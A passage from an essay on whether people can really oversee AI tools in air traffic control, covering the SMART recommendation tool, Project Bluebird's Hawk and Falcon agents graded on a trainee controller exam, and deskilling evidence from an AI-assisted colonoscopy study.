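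Three groups look at each recommendation before it takes effect, which seems to satisfy the condition about colleagues. But a local manager may assume that the specialists have checked the data, while the specialists assume that the manager will catch any local problem. An observer could ask each group what it checks and what it leaves to the others, to find any problems that all three would miss.

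SMART is less than three months old and no field study of it in service has been published, so outsiders can't yet verify the claim that people remain in charge of it. There doesn't seem to be a field study of the most similar tool either, which is the software that SMART's maker, Air Space Intelligence, already supplies to airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), Bret Peyton of Alaska Airlines recalls that it "took a while" to convince dispatchers that this software was a decision aid and wouldn't "run rogue". This is a manager's memory of persuading them, and it would be more useful to know which recommendations the dispatchers still reject.

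The Denver study remains the best model for finding out whether operators really oversee an aid. Its observers saw that traffic managers were too busy during a rush to reset a feature they had praised in a survey. For SMART, researchers could place one observer with the specialists in Washington, one at the command centre and one at a local facility, and follow the same recommendations through all three. They should include days with thunderstorms, when there will be many recommendations and little time to consider each.

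### AI agents that sat a controller's exam

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is developing AI agents that do the air traffic controller's job of deciding which instructions to give to aircraft. The agents work only in simulation so far. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested two of them in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, using an adapted version of the exam that NATS gives to trainee controllers.

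The trainees take a five-month basic course with about 30 simulator practice exercises set in an invented sector called Medway. NATS grades them on six areas of competence. The researchers held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide what a machine could fairly be tested on, and kept four areas: safety, controlling, planning, and coordination with other sectors. They left out communication and "human factors", which includes a student's attitude and resilience. The agents could practise on the training exercises but, like human students, did not see the exam exercises beforehand.

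For each agent, an instructor watched three half-hour simulations and wrote a report on each. A certified assessor then read the three reports together and graded each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

One agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts. The other, Falcon, plans a path for each aircraft and keeps adjusting the paths to find a safe and efficient solution.

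The table shows whether the assessor found each agent satisfactory in each area.

| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither agent passed, though Hawk improved a great deal in seven months, partly because the developers could act on the assessors' written comments. After the first round, for example, an assessor noted that three aircraft had left the sector at the wrong height. The developers changed Hawk's priorities, and in the second round every aircraft left at the agreed height.

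Falcon never let two aircraft get closer than the minimum, and the assessors found that Hawk also maintained separation throughout. But trainees must also learn to "ensure" separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller gives no more. For example, if one aircraft has to climb through another's height, a controller may stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until they have passed. The aircraft then stay apart even if the radio fails or the controller is distracted. The assessors found that Hawk gave one unsafe instruction and failed to ensure separation six times, errors that a computer counting only losses of separation would have missed.

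An air traffic control agent's technique affects how much time its supervisor has to intervene. If the agent has ensured separation between aircraft, a supervisor who notices a problem late still has time to take over. If it hasn't, the supervisor may take over two aircraft that will come too close unless someone acts immediately.

Carvell and colleagues also checked whether the grading was consistent. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. Their agreement was 0.59 and 0.64 on two measures where 1 is perfect, far higher than chance would produce. Carvell and colleagues call this strong, though it leaves some room for instructors to disagree about a particular run. The instructors were at least as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring trainees, which offers some reassurance that they can judge a machine fairly.

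The exam was easier than real controlling in several ways. The agents didn't have to talk to pilots or update flight strips, agreements with other sectors were fixed in advance, and the researchers could switch off the wind. The exam also covered only the first stage of a controller's training. The agents were prototypes, and neither uses the kind of machine learning behind the strongest current AI systems, so their grades are a poor guide to what an agent could achieve now.

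The people in these tests were examiners whose only task was to watch the agent and write down its faults. They weren't responsible for any aircraft. The results are therefore useful for judging the agents, but they provide almost no evidence of whether a working controller could oversee them. To help answer that question, researchers could put a controller in charge of Hawk during the same exercises and count how many of the faults marked by an instructor the controller corrects in time. They would also have to count how often the controller interferes with a good instruction.

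### Supervising an agent or taking its advice

Procter and Rouncefield, whose fieldwork is part of the same project, describe two ways an agent might work with a controller, though the details are still undecided. In one, the agent controls the sector and the controller supervises, intervening if a proposed action seems wrong. In the other, the controller runs the sector and the agent recommends actions the controller can accept or reject.

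The advisory role satisfies more of the conditions. Controllers who make the decisions have to follow the traffic, so they are more likely to have their own opinion before they see the agent's. They also stay in practice. A supervisor has to build a picture of the traffic by watching the agent's decisions. Because doing nothing counts as agreement, it is very hard for an observer or accident investigator to tell whether the supervisor approved an instruction or didn't look at it.

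However, the advisory role could turn into the supervisory one without any change in procedures. If the agent is usually right and traffic grows, controllers may start accepting recommendations as fast as they appear. Researchers could detect this by timing acceptances. If a controller who used to take ten seconds over a recommendation now takes one, and no longer glances at the radar first, the agent is in effect controlling the sector. Managers might welcome the change because it lets each controller handle more aircraft, and they would find it difficult to go back once they had raised traffic to that level.

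Procter and Rouncefield want interfaces that help controllers judge the agent as they work, so that controllers don't have to do all the adapting. They also suggest that controllers rotate between roles, keep doing some hands-on controlling, and get training in the agent's methods and limits. These proposals are sensible and based on how controllers treat their present tools, but nobody has yet observed them in use with a controller and an agent handling live traffic.

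### Whether operators keep the skill to take over

The most discussed evidence that people lose skill when AI helps them comes from medicine. In August 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of four Polish centres. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and the AI tool marks suspicious spots on the live video. The centres introduced the tool at the end of 2021 and afterwards did some examinations with it and some without.

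The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall can't be put down to beginners who had never learned to work without help.

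A fall of this size would matter to patients, but the study can't show that the AI caused it. The patients before and after were different people, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had recorded. The centres were also busier, with 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and hurried doctors may find less. Even with the tool on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, lower than their rate before it arrived. Lost skill could explain that if the tool made up for only part of the loss, but so could a change in the patients or the workload. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have concentrated less when they knew the tool was off.

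The study is therefore a good reason to measure skill in other jobs, but it can't reliably predict how much skill controllers would lose, because searching a video for small growths isn't much like planning the paths of a dozen aircraft. The Polish doctors also kept doing the whole examination themselves, whereas a controller supervising an agent would stop doing the central part of the job. Based on Bainbridge's argument, we would expect controllers to lose more skill than the doctors did.

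UK controllers already have to spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic, Procter and Rouncefield report. The requirement keeps them familiar with a sector's traffic and equipment. Controllers now do the work by hand during all of those hours, so the requirement doesn't show that 14 hours a month is enough to prepare them to take over from a failed agent at a busy moment.

If controllers began supervising agents, the regulator would have to decide what counts towards the 14 hours. If supervising counted, a controller could stay qualified while giving hardly any instructions. Counting only hands-on control would protect the skill better, provided that the hours included heavy traffic. Managers would be tempted to schedule those hours on quiet mornings, when the agent is least needed.
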